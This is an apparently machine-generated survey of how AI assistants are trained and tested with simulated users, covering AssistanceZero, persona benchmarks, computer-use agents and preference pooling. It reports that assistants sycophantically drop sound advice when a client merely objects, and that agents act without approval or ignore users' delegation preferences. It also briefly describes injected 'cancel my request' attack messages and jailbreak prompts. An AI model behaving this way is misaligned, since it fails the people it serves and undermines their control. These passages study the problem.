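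A stronger design would retrain the robots on more varied principals. Each trait would have one low and one high score from the training range, which makes 16 personas. Leaving out one pair of scores, such as low risk tolerance with high impatience, would remove four personas and leave twelve for training. The robots would still train with cautious people and with impatient people, but not with anyone who is both.

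The first robot's score with the four missing personas would not be enough to measure the effect of unfamiliarity, because cautious, impatient principals may be difficult for any robot to serve. A second robot should therefore also train with twelve personas, including those four but leaving out the cautious, patient ones. If the first robot obeys 6 per cent of risky commands from cautious, impatient principals and the second obeys 5 per cent, the unfamiliar combination accounts for about 1 percentage point, and the other 5 would remain even with practice. Comparing how often the robots obey risky commands, rather than how often harm follows, prevents the violation probability from affecting the result.

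The four traits form six pairs, and each pair has four combinations of low and high, so there are 24 sets of personas to leave out. With five training runs per set, the experiment takes 120 runs. Kuzmenko and Shvai report that their runs took at most ten minutes on an ordinary Apple processor, so one computer could finish in about 20 hours. Repeating the experiment without the persona descriptions would double the total time and show whether robots can recognise an unusual principal from her behaviour. PPO-LSTM would be the natural choice for that version because its memory retains information from earlier steps.

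Trait scores outside the training range belong in a separate test that changes one trait at a time. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context* describes a mixed test, in which one factor goes beyond its training range while another stays within it. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses separate sets of environments for training, interpolation and extrapolation.

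The results should also separate the principal's fixed traits from changes the robot causes. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes this distinction for reinforcement learning in general. In EED Gym, an early mistake can reduce trust, which shifts the refusal threshold for every later command. Starting each principal with the same trust and reporting the first few commands separately would show whether a robot misjudged an unusual principal from the beginning or made one early mistake that affected the rest of the episode.

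## Whether assistants trained on simulated principals work for real people

EED Gym trained and tested its robots only with simulated people. Developers often train language-model assistants with simulated people too, because reinforcement learning needs more conversations than they could collect from volunteers. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, a single training run used about 100,000 conversations.

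A user simulator is a program, often a language model, that plays the principal. It is part of the assistant's training environment because it determines how the conversation continues after each reply. If the simulator behaves in only a few ways, the assistant learns what works for those behaviors.

Suppose a request is ambiguous. Guessing what the principal wants is worth 7 on average, while asking her is worth 10 if she answers and 2 if she ignores the question. An assistant trained with a simulator that always answers learns to ask every time. If real people answer only half the time, asking is worth 6 on average, so the assistant should guess. More training with the same simulator would not correct the mistake.

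Simulators tend to be too cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators behaved more uniformly than the people, gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. They also tended to rate the assistant more favourably.

### AssistanceZero

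The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues built shows that training with simulated people can carry over to real ones. The principal builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see, so the assistant has to infer the blueprint from what she does. Every correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point and every incorrect one loses 1. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, so the assistant cannot keep a separate probability for each.

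PPO, the algorithm behind the EED Gym robots, did badly at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of many PPO variants built only 7 per cent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PPO struggled because it had to learn to predict the house while also learning to act on its predictions, all from very noisy rewards.

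AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A neural network reads the history $h$ of the game and predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A search procedure then tries out possible actions. For each one, it draws a human response from the network's predictions, adds both actions to the history to get $h'$, and estimates the reward as an average over the possible houses:

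$$\hat{R} = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\,\hat{p}(\theta \mid h').$$

If the network gives a 70 per cent probability that a brick belongs at an empty location, placing one immediately earns an expected $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ points. At 40 per cent, the expected score is $-0.2$, so the assistant has reason to wait for more evidence. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158.

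The assistant's network learns to predict people by interacting with a simulated person. If the simulated person behaves unrealistically, the assistant misinterprets real people's actions and plans for responses they will not give.

#### Eight human models

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to build houses efficiently, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of real players, who built alone in half of the games and with an expert human helper in the other half. The last three, called piKL models, combined this imitation with planning.

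The table shows each model's error in predicting the actions of people building alone, and how much of a house the model completed by itself. An error of 1.98 means that the model typically gave the person's actual next action a probability of about 14 per cent. The PPO model typically gave it a probability of about one in 200,000.

| Human model | Prediction error | House complete after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
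|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo games | 2.11 | 8% | 30% |
| Imitation, assisted games | 2.13 | 10% | 40% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 25% | 66% |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 26% | 74% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

The reinforcement-learning models built much faster than people and predicted them poorly. The imitation models predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated during a game. The piKL models predicted people almost as well and built at about human speed.

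The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. But this test favours the models based on recordings, because six of the eight learned from the same 18 games. Only five people played those games, and only one was new to Minecraft, so the human models had little chance to learn how unusual players behave.

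#### The study with real players

Sixteen people each built a house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an imitation-trained assistant, and with an expert human helper. The imitation-trained assistant was first trained on 10,000 simulated games to predict builders' actions, and then trained to copy an expert helper.

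| Helper | Average helpfulness, 1 to 5 | 90 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained assistant | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 0.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the rest.

The AssistanceZero assistant in this study was trained with the piKL human model based on all the games. No participant played with an assistant trained on a different human model, so the study cannot show how much the choice of model mattered to real people. The study also compared whole training methods, and the imitation-trained assistant had built only 3 per cent of the house even with a simulated person.

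### Role-playing and fine-tuned simulators

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* used real people to test how the choice of simulator affects the trained assistant. The researchers trained copies of one small language model in the same way, changing only the simulated user. Each simulator received a summary, hidden from the assistant, of what the user wanted. After up to five exchanges, two other language models graded the assistant's help.

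The simplest simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the users' side of about 270,000 real chatbot conversations.

In the human study, the researchers randomly assigned each of 283 people a type of writing task, such as a blog post. Each person chose a specific goal from a list and worked towards it for at least five turns. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked the better one:

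| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-play | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Role-play training therefore had no detectable benefit for these people, while training with the fine-tuned simulator had a moderate one.

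#### Persona prompts and larger simulators

The researchers tested more simulators on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations with checklists for judging the assistant's next reply. Some of the role-playing simulators opened with a real user's first message. Others also followed a persona prompt, a short description of how to behave.

| Simulator used in training | Size, billions of parameters | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
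|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 14 | 55.4% |
| Role-play with a real first message | 14 | 59.9% |
| Role-play with a real first message and personas | 14 | 61.3% |
| Role-play with a real first message and personas | 32 | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 7 | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 14 | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 32 | 75.0% |

Most of the assistant's improvement came from the real first message, though the paper credits the persona prompts. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with personas won 51.0 per cent of the time against the one trained without them, which is within the margin of error.

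The prompts described only four kinds of user: a default user, one who was impatient, one who made frequent typing errors, and one who asked side questions that the assistant could not answer. The simulator followed one description per conversation, so the assistant never practised with, for example, an impatient user who also asked side questions.

Making the role-playing simulator larger did not significantly improve the assistant. The researchers suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a real user. A larger fine-tuned simulator did help, perhaps because it captured more of the variety in the real conversations.

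#### Testing each assistant with other simulators

The researchers also paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. The last simulator in this table was trained on a separate set of real conversations, mostly with newer chatbots. The scores are averages of the grading models' ratings, out of 100.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-play | Trained with role-play and personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
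|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The role-play assistant looks as good as the best assistant when tested only with the simulator it was trained with, but it falls about 10 points behind when tested with the two fine-tuned simulators. Testing across simulators is much cheaper than a human study, and here it correctly predicted which assistant people would prefer.

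The score with simulated users did not predict how much real people would benefit. Even with the fine-tuned simulators, role-play training raised the score by 12 points, but people saw no improvement. One reason may be that the same language models graded the assistants in training and in this test, so the assistants could have learned to produce responses that those models score highly. The human study also covered only writing tasks.

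*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that fine-tuned simulators often imitate people better than role-playing ones but are harder to adapt to new user profiles. This is a drawback for studying unusual principals. A designer can easily tell a role-playing model to be cautious, impatient and unreceptive to advice, though it may do so unrealistically. A fine-tuned simulator will seldom behave like such people if they were rare in its training data.

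### Training with 1,000 personas

A designer could also try to cover unusual people by simulating many more of them. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant that offers help without being asked and so has to judge when an interruption is welcome. They took 1,000 personas from a collection based on US census statistics. For each one, a language model wrote a week of activities and then responded to the assistant's suggestions as that persona.

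Training with 100 personas instead of 10 clearly improved the assistant's timing and its ratings from simulated users, but both measures fell slightly with 1,000. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the extra personas mostly repeated preferences the assistant had already seen, which would mean that more personas help only when they add new behaviour.

The experiment does not establish this, because it did not vary the number of personas and the variety of their behaviour separately. Each persona also contributed 100 activities, so the amount of training data grew tenfold at each step. Some of the first gain may have come from more examples rather than more kinds of people.

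The results also depended heavily on which language model played the user in the test:

| Model playing the user | Timing decisions that suited the user | Average rating, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40% | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 0.62 |

GPT-4.1 had also helped create the training data, which probably explains why the assistant's timing was good with the GPT-4.1 users. The Llama users gave the highest ratings even though the assistant chose the wrong moment more than half the time. A simulated user's satisfaction can therefore be a poor guide to whether the assistant served that user well.

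In one study, 34 people read short scenarios and preferred the trained assistant's response to a baseline response in 62 per cent of comparisons. Xuan and colleagues treat this figure as descriptive. The study did not compare assistants trained with different numbers of personas, so it cannot show whether variety in training helped real people.

### Learning to ask better questions

Training with role-playing simulators did carry over to people in a narrower task. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask questions before it produces an image. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A language model that knew the full description played the user and answered the assistant's questions. The assistant then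 wrote its own description and was rewarded according to the share of missing details it recovered.

The untrained assistant recovered 28 per cent of the missing details when it could ask one question about each, and the trained assistant recovered 78 per cent. Without questions, both recovered about 14 per cent, so training had improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses.

In the human study, 76 people completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a picture, wrote a request for it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Each person used both assistants without further training on either. The trained assistant's descriptions and images matched the originals significantly better, and people spent less time on each round:

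| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time, seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Improvement in the description's similarity to the original | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Improvement in the image's similarity to the original | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers about 17 words longer, so each exchange required more reading and writing.

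Two features of the task may explain why role-play worked here but not in the writing study. The simulated user only had to answer questions about a fixed description, which requires much less realism than a whole conversation. The reward also depended on specific missing facts, not on a general grade for helpfulness. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

#### Impatient users

Pranav M R and colleagues also trained a version of the assistant with impatient simulated users, who could stop answering at any point. If the assistant may ask at most $B$ questions, the probability that the user answers no more than $b$ of them is

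$$P(\text{answers} \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}.$$

The impatient simulated user answers about 6.5 questions on average when the limit is ten. The researchers expected that training with this user could teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first, but it gave no clear advantage. In tests with impatient simulated users, the assistant trained with impatient users recovered 66 per cent of the missing details, and the one trained with patient users recovered 69 per cent.

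The formula may be a poor model of impatience because it sets the stopping point at random, regardless of what the assistant asks. Real people answered fewer questions when the questions were better, perhaps because they stopped once they felt they had said enough. The assistant would have a different incentive if the simulator made patience depend on the value of the questions.

The benefit for the most impatient people is also uncertain. The trained assistant had a clear advantage in rounds where people answered three to five questions, but no significant advantage in rounds where they answered one or none, which made up at least a quarter of the total. Its main improvement is in asking questions, so a person who refuses to answer any cannot gain much from it.

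### Whom the averages leave out

None of the four human studies reports results separately for people with rare combinations of traits. In the writing study, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 per cent of comparisons. The result would be the same whether everyone preferred its replies 58.1 per cent of the time, or nine people in ten preferred them 63 per cent of the time and the tenth only 14 per cent.

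The studies also gave participants little room to be inconsistent. The Minecraft players had a blueprint, the people describing pictures could look at the target throughout, and the writers chose their goal before they started. Many real principals change their minds during a task or discover what they want only after seeing a first attempt. The writing study required at least five turns, so it could not show whether an impatient person would have given up sooner.

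Reanalysing the existing data person by person would help only a little. If everyone in the writing study had the same 58 per cent chance of preferring the better assistant at each turn, about one participant in ten would still choose it at most once in five turns by luck. To find people whom an assistant really serves badly, researchers would need many more choices from each person, including repeated choices on the same request on different days to measure how consistent that person is.

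## Testing language-model assistants with unusual simulated users

In a persona test, researchers give an assistant the same task many times and change only the simulated user. Each simulated user follows a profile that sets traits such as patience or trust, so researchers can report a separate score for each kind of user and show differences that an average would hide. These scores mean little unless the simulated users behave as their profiles describe, and they often do so only in part.

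### How a persona test works

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaChatBench*, tested 20 language models on 806 tasks in health, coding, mathematics, finance, customer service and travel. Their test works as follows:

1. A language model plays the user. It receives the facts of the task and a private persona card, which describes the user's traits and needs.
2. It talks with the assistant, which sees the conversation but not the card.
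3. An evaluator scores the outcome. In coding, for example, the final program has to pass a set of hidden tests.
4. A judge, usually another language model, decides how well the assistant met the needs that the user expressed.
5. An auditor, also a language model, checks whether the simulated user kept to the card and the facts.

GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's lighter models, filled most of the supporting roles.

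The judge ignores needs that the user never mentions, so a user's unspoken confusion does not lower the needs score. Only 291 of the 1,000 health conversations between personas and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol received a needs score.

### Five patients with the same illness

In the health tasks, the assistant plays a doctor who can only ask questions and give advice. Deng and colleagues prepared 200 medical cases and paired each with five personas. The medical facts, the opening complaint and the assistant's first reply are the same for all five. The outcome score, coverage, measures how much of a list of relevant questions and checks the assistant completed. Scores in the table are out of 100 and averaged over the 20 models.

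| Persona | Knows medical terms, volunteers facts | Private, impatient | Initial trust | Coverage | Needs met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive novice | No | No | High | 51.9 | 94.1 |
| Private novice | No | Yes | High | 51.0 | 81.1 |
| Guarded novice | No | Yes | Low | 51.2 | 80.5 |
| Informed contributor | Yes | No | High | 58.1 | 95.0 |
| Informed questioner | Yes | No | Low | 57.9 | 95.2 |

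The private novice and guarded novice personas differ only in trust, as do the two informed patient personas. Within each pair, coverage differs by about 0.2 points.

The other traits matter more, and they affect different scores. The receptive novice and the informed contributor differ only in what they know and volunteer, which changes coverage by about 6 points and needs met by almost nothing. The receptive novice and the private novice differ only in privacy and patience. Their coverage is nearly the same, but needs met is 13 points lower for the private novice. Part of that gap may come from harder requests, since the private novice wants brevity and reasons for sensitive questions, while the receptive novice wants plain language.

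The panel includes five of the 32 possible combinations of its five two-level traits. Every persona with medical knowledge also shows initiative, and every persona concerned about privacy is also impatient. No persona is both medically knowledgeable and impatient. The panel therefore measures how service varies between fairly familiar kinds of people. In addition, outsiders cannot tell which combinations were rare in a commercial model's training, so a persona test of such a model is not strictly a test on a held-out population.

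A designer could fill the gaps by drawing each trait at random. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a test framework from the payments company PayPal, does this with the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The program scores each trait from 0 to 1 and turns the scores into written instructions for the user simulator. A simulated user with agreeableness of 0.1 and neuroticism of 0.9 is confrontational and emotional. Because the program draws each score separately, it can produce combinations that few real people have.

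The published experiments are too small to show much about how assistants handle unusual simulated users. In one experiment, a customer-support assistant passed the same task 50 per cent of the time with one persona and 100 per cent with another. But the experiment covered only five tasks, four personas and 19 conversations, so one or two failures could account for the difference. Even if an assistant had a 75 per cent chance of success with every persona, it would pass exactly one of two attempts with a given persona 38 per cent of the time.

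#### The worst-served patient

The table compares some models' averages in the health test with their scores for the persona they served worst:

| Model | Coverage, average | Coverage, worst persona | Needs met, average | Needs met, worst persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 62.3 | 60.6 | 80.1 | 63.1 |
| Fable 5.1 | 61.0 | 58.3 | 91.4 | 77.5 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 60.4 | 58.8 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
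| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0 | 54.2 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41.0 | 36.1 | 98.5 | 93.9 |

Muse Glimmer covers nearly the same material with every patient, but it meets only about half of the guarded novice's expressed needs. GPT-6 Sol does almost everything that patients ask but leaves out most of what a doctor should cover. In one case, it received the full score for meeting the needs of both the private novice and the informed contributor, but its coverage score was 27 with the novice and 69 with the contributor. An impatient patient who asks for a short consultation may get one that omits important facts, with no way of knowing that they are missing.

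### When the outcome and the user disagree

In customer service, the same split is reversed for one persona, who doubts her own account of events and wants the assistant to check a fact against her order record. Assistants can close her case without checking it. They complete her task more often than any other persona's, with an average of 78.7, but meet only 37.1 per cent of her expressed needs, the lowest figure of any persona in that area.

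Even strong models' performance varies widely with the type of user. GPT-6 Astra completed 94.7 per cent of tasks for the self-doubting user and 72.0 per cent of the same tasks for a user who asks for reasons. Requests for reasons sometimes led assistants to pass the case to a manager when the company's policy was to close it.

#### Agents that act in a web browser

Misreading a user is more serious when an assistant can spend money or send messages. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as computer-use agents, which click and type in a browser on someone's behalf. The benchmark has 74 tasks, such as booking a stay or hiring a freelancer, and 44 personas in four groups: experts, older adults, young adults and practical people with a deadline. Each persona has 37 attributes, including patience, risk tolerance and eyesight.

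The user simulator rewrites the original instruction in the persona's own words and answers up to five questions from the agent. The agent never sees the original instruction or the profile. The table shows the percentage of the original requirements that agents completed.

| Model | Original instruction | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 76.8 | 48.4 | 43.2 (older) |
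| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.4 | 41.8 | 36.0 (older) |
| Grok 4.6 | 68.4 | 49.4 | 44.3 (young) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.8 | 46.6 | 43.3 (practical) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.5 | 43.4 | 37.5 (older) |
| All nine models | 68.9 | 44.1 | 40.2 (older) |

Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks second of the nine models on the original instructions but seventh with simulated older adults. Agents can do much worse with a single persona than with its group overall. On food tasks, agents completed 58 per cent of the requirements when given the original instructions and 20 per cent when a simulated older adult asked.

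Bad service explains only part of this drop. Li and colleagues looked for the main cause in each of the 1,230 runs where a persona scored below the original instruction. In 60 per cent, the agent attempted what the user had asked for but got some of it wrong. In 17 per cent, the agent missed only requirements the user had never mentioned. In another 11 per cent, the user had asked to see a draft or review the result first, so the agent was right to stop, but the checker still recorded a failure. For example, an older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before anything went to a freelancer. The agent stopped before sending the offer and failed the task, but the simulated user rated it 5 out of 5. The completion score therefore understates how well agents serve cautious principals.

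Giving GPT-6 Astra the user's full profile did not close the gap. Its completion of information tasks fell by 2.7 points, and its completion of action tasks rose by 2.8, which is within the margin of error. Requiring it to ask at least one question before acting changed its overall completion for personas from 43.4 to 42.1 per cent. The likely reason is that agents ask about the wrong things. Only 24 per cent of the 609 questions in the main experiment concerned a requirement the user had left out.

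### Users who delegate and users who review

Principals also differ in how much they want an assistant to do before it checks with them. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, built Proactivity-Gym to test agents that start work without a request. It has ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days, and three kinds of user. In a shopping scenario, the user is considering a monitor and cable for £160:

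- The Reviewer wants to approve everything, even saving a purchase plan.
- The Planner lets the agent save the plan but wants to approve the purchase.
- The Operator lets the agent buy the items by itself.

All three still want to approve any later claim for a refund or replacement, so the agent cannot simply sort people into trusting and distrustful.

Oh and colleagues tested nine models in 23 combinations with different agent software. For each task, they recorded whether the agent did nothing, prepared something quietly, made a suggestion or acted, and whether the user wanted that. The best combination, which used Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preference in 54 per cent of tasks, and the worst in 36 per cent. Agents were better suited to users who want to review than to users who delegate. When the user wanted the agent to act, it made no valid attempt in 77 per cent of cases, and even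 Claude Opus 5 failed to act in 46 per cent. Work-quality scores hardly differed between the three users, so a test that measured only quality would not have detected the mismatch.

Thirty people then read week-long logs of an agent at work and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The agent's work was always correct, but it sometimes acted without approval or asked for it when the user had already delegated. Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when the agent went from respecting the user's preference to ignoring it, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back to respecting it. The language models that judged trust in the main experiment gave much more lenient ratings, which mostly followed the quality of the work. A persona test that relies on such judges could therefore give a good score to an agent that a cautious principal would stop using. However, the 30 readers all knew language models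 well, and they rated an imagined situation.

### Whether simulated users show their traits

*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the models that play simulated users rather than the assistants. It gives each of 20 models a profile with hundreds of attributes, then an everyday task. One attribute should decide the choice, but the task never names it. For example, a vegan persona might have to order dinner from a menu that doesn't label the vegan dishes. Other tasks depend on several attributes at once, such as those of a programmer who writes no comments, indents by two spaces and avoids error handling.

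Every model did worse with several traits than with one. Three of the models below also play the users in the tests already described:

| Model | One trait, % passed | Several traits, % passed | Plays the users in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.7 | 82.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.0 | 80.9 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6 | 80.6 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 76.8 | 51.8 | PersonaCUABench |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.4 | 45.7 | PersonaChatBench (mostly) |
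| Qwen 3.8 27B | 72.4 | 52.9 | Proactivity-Gym (wording only) |

The benchmarks thus rely on models that often lose part of a combination, although better actors exist.

Huang and colleagues caution that the drop does not prove that combining traits is harder in itself. A model that keeps each trait 75 per cent of the time would keep two independent traits together 56 per cent of the time and three 42 per cent. For a persona test, the cause matters less than the fact that the full combination often fails to appear. When the six OpenAI models in the study failed a task with several traits, they had usually kept at least one of them.

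Simulated users also stick to their assigned traits less reliably under pressure. In the chat tasks, where the other speaker keeps suggesting choices that don't fit the persona, the median pass rate for food preferences was 49 per cent, compared with 81 per cent in questionnaires. Attitudes to risk were more stable, with a median of at least 75 per cent in every setting. A simulated user with low receptivity may therefore give in where a real one would refuse, which would make the assistant look more persuasive than it is. That would fit the earlier comparison with 451 real people, in which simulated users objected too little when something went wrong.

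#### What the audits check

In PersonaCUABench's own audit, a language model read everything that each simulated user wrote and looked for 11 features of the user's profile. On average, users clearly expressed 15 per cent of them, or fewer than two per conversation. In a third of the conversations, they clearly expressed none. Accessibility needs almost never came up.

The audit also found that simulated users contradicted their profiles in 11 per cent of conversations. About half of the contradictions came from experts who were supposed to want every detail but asked for a short answer. Excluding all conversations with contradictions changed the average drop in completion only from 24.8 to 24.9 points, so they do not explain the drop. The check does not cover profiles whose own traits conflict with each other, so it cannot show how agents cope with them.

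In PersonaChatBench, about 96 per cent of the audited non-health conversations passed. The auditor has instructions not to count an unexpressed trait as a contradiction, which is reasonable because real people don't display every trait in every conversation. But a persona described as guarded and impatient can then pass while behaving like an ordinary polite user.

The health audit measured how often the simulator expressed a persona's traits when the conversation gave it a chance to. The rate was 81 per cent for the informed contributor, 18 per cent for the guarded novice, and 34 per cent for the private novice, who differs from the guarded one only in having more trust. The simulator apparently expressed trust more readily than distrust. The tiny effect of trust on coverage may therefore mean that distrust doesn't affect these assistants, or that the simulator rarely expressed it.

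### How a missing trait inflates the score

Weak expression matters most for unusual combinations, because a simulator that drops one of two conflicting traits turns the user into an ordinary one. Suppose an assistant serves a user who is both cautious and impatient well 40 per cent of the time, and anyone with at most one of these traits 90 per cent of the time. If the simulator keeps each trait three times in four, independently, both traits appear in 56 per cent of conversations. The measured score is then

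$$0.56 \times 40 + 0.44 \times 90 \approx 62.$$

The assistant appears to handle this persona fairly well, but it actually fails her more often than not. Adding a third trait makes the problem worse, because all three would appear in only 42 per cent of conversations. The assistant can also appear to handle a persona worse than it does, if the ordinary version of the user is harder to serve than the unusual one.

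Scoring only the conversations in which both traits are visible would help, but it would also introduce a bias, because the assistant affects which traits come up. If an assistant never asks a sensitive question, a patient who values privacy has no reason to object, so the filter would remove conversations that went well for her. Reporting the score with and without the filter would at least show how much the filter changes it.

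A more reliable method is to use fixed rules for the simulated user's key decisions. In Proactivity-Gym, such rules determine whether the user approves a request, based on the persona, the simulated time, earlier decisions and the user's current trust. The language model only puts the decision into words, and nothing it writes can grant extra permission. A designer could similarly make a user cautious and impatient by having them refuse any purchase above a set level of risk and leave after the second question. Each trait would then affect every conversation in which its rule applied. But real caution and impatience are less regular, and an assistant could learn the rules.

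### Users who contradict themselves

Persona tests are mostly unsuited to inconsistent principals, because their designers want coherent users. In PersonaChatBench, simulators must keep the facts fixed and auditors must flag contradictions of the persona, though a user may change her mind after a good explanation. A user who asks for opposite things on different days would look like a faulty simulation. The benchmark does include five travel scenarios about revisions, which it scores separately.

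Its finance tasks are closer to this problem because they include sceptical and contrarian clients who dispute the assistant's advice. In one conversation, GPT-6 Astra recommended one way to hedge an investment, then withdrew the recommendation when the client objected without offering new facts. Its score for the advice fell from 64.8 to 53.4, while the judge gave it full marks for meeting the client's needs. Of the 17 answers to this question that began with the experts' preferred recommendation, the recommendation was dropped in 16 after the challenge. The alternatives were not necessarily wrong, but an assistant that gives way so easily gives a principal's passing doubt more weight than her original goal.

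PersonaCUABench also produced changes of mind by accident. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask a question before acting on the original instruction, the simulated user sometimes added a new condition in its reply. Completion of action tasks fell from 58.3 to 47.2 per cent. The checker compares the result with the original instruction, so an agent could lose points for following the new condition.

AgentWorld can insert a message such as "cancel my request" in the user's name, but it counts the message as an attack. A real user who has changed their mind could send the same message. An assistant should resist the attacker and obey the user, but if the message is its only evidence, it can only ask for confirmation. A fair test of contradictory instructions would need to specify in advance whether the message comes from the user or an attacker. It should also give credit for a question that establishes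 who sent the message, which a checker written for one correct final state will not do.

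## Averaging over principals, personalizing to them, and the risks of each

Developers usually train a language-model assistant on the choices of many people. They show each person two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use the pooled choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. The reward model's input does not include who made each choice, so it gives a single score to an answer that some people want and others do not. The alternative is to personalize by estimating what each principal wants and adapting the assistant accordingly.

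### What pooling does to a minority

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe an assistant that helps students apply to college. It has to learn whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of the students who give feedback have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth $-1$ to them. For the other 20 per cent it is worth 20. On average, mentioning the grant is worth

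$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 20 = 3.2.$$

But each student only picks the answer she prefers, so 80 per cent of the choices favour the answer without the grant, and the data don't show how much the other 20 per cent need it. A standard reward model, which assumes noisily rational choices, fits these data by scoring the answer without the grant higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. An assistant that maximizes the score then leaves the grant out for everyone.

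Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when people compare every pair of answers equally often in a large dataset, the pooled reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. Suppose 60 per cent of travellers rank the risky trip first, then the sure trip, then a night bus, while 40 per cent rank the sure trip first, then the bus, then the risky trip. The sure trip scores 70 per cent and the risky trip 60 per cent, so the model ranks the sure trip first even though most travellers prefer the risky one.

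| Trip | Score if everyone is honest | Score if the 60 per cent claim to prefer the bus to the sure trip |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sure | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Night bus | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If travellers answer honestly, the sure trip wins even though most of them prefer the risky one. The risky trip would have won if the bus, which nobody ranks first, had not been an option. The majority can also make the risky trip win by lying about how they rank the bus. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who rate answers for AI companies have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

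Pooling does less harm when people differ only through random error. If the errors follow the same distribution for every answer, the pooled ranking usually matches the ranking by average value. In other cases it may not, and no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average values.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. A wide range suggests that people judged the answer differently for reasons missing from the data. They tested the model on choices people made partly by helpfulness and partly by harmlessness. An ordinary pooled model scored a harmful response above a safe one for 25.1 per cent of jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to get around an assistant's safety training. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range cut this to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness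 fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The method still produces one ranking for everybody, so the assistant cannot use it to work out which student needs the grant.

### One unknown principal or several at once

An assistant that could identify the low-income students would mention the grant only to them. The conflict arises because the assistant is serving one principal without knowing that principal's type, so better information would remove it. When one action affects several principals, as when an assistant books a trip for a whole family, the conflict remains even if the assistant knows what each of them wants.

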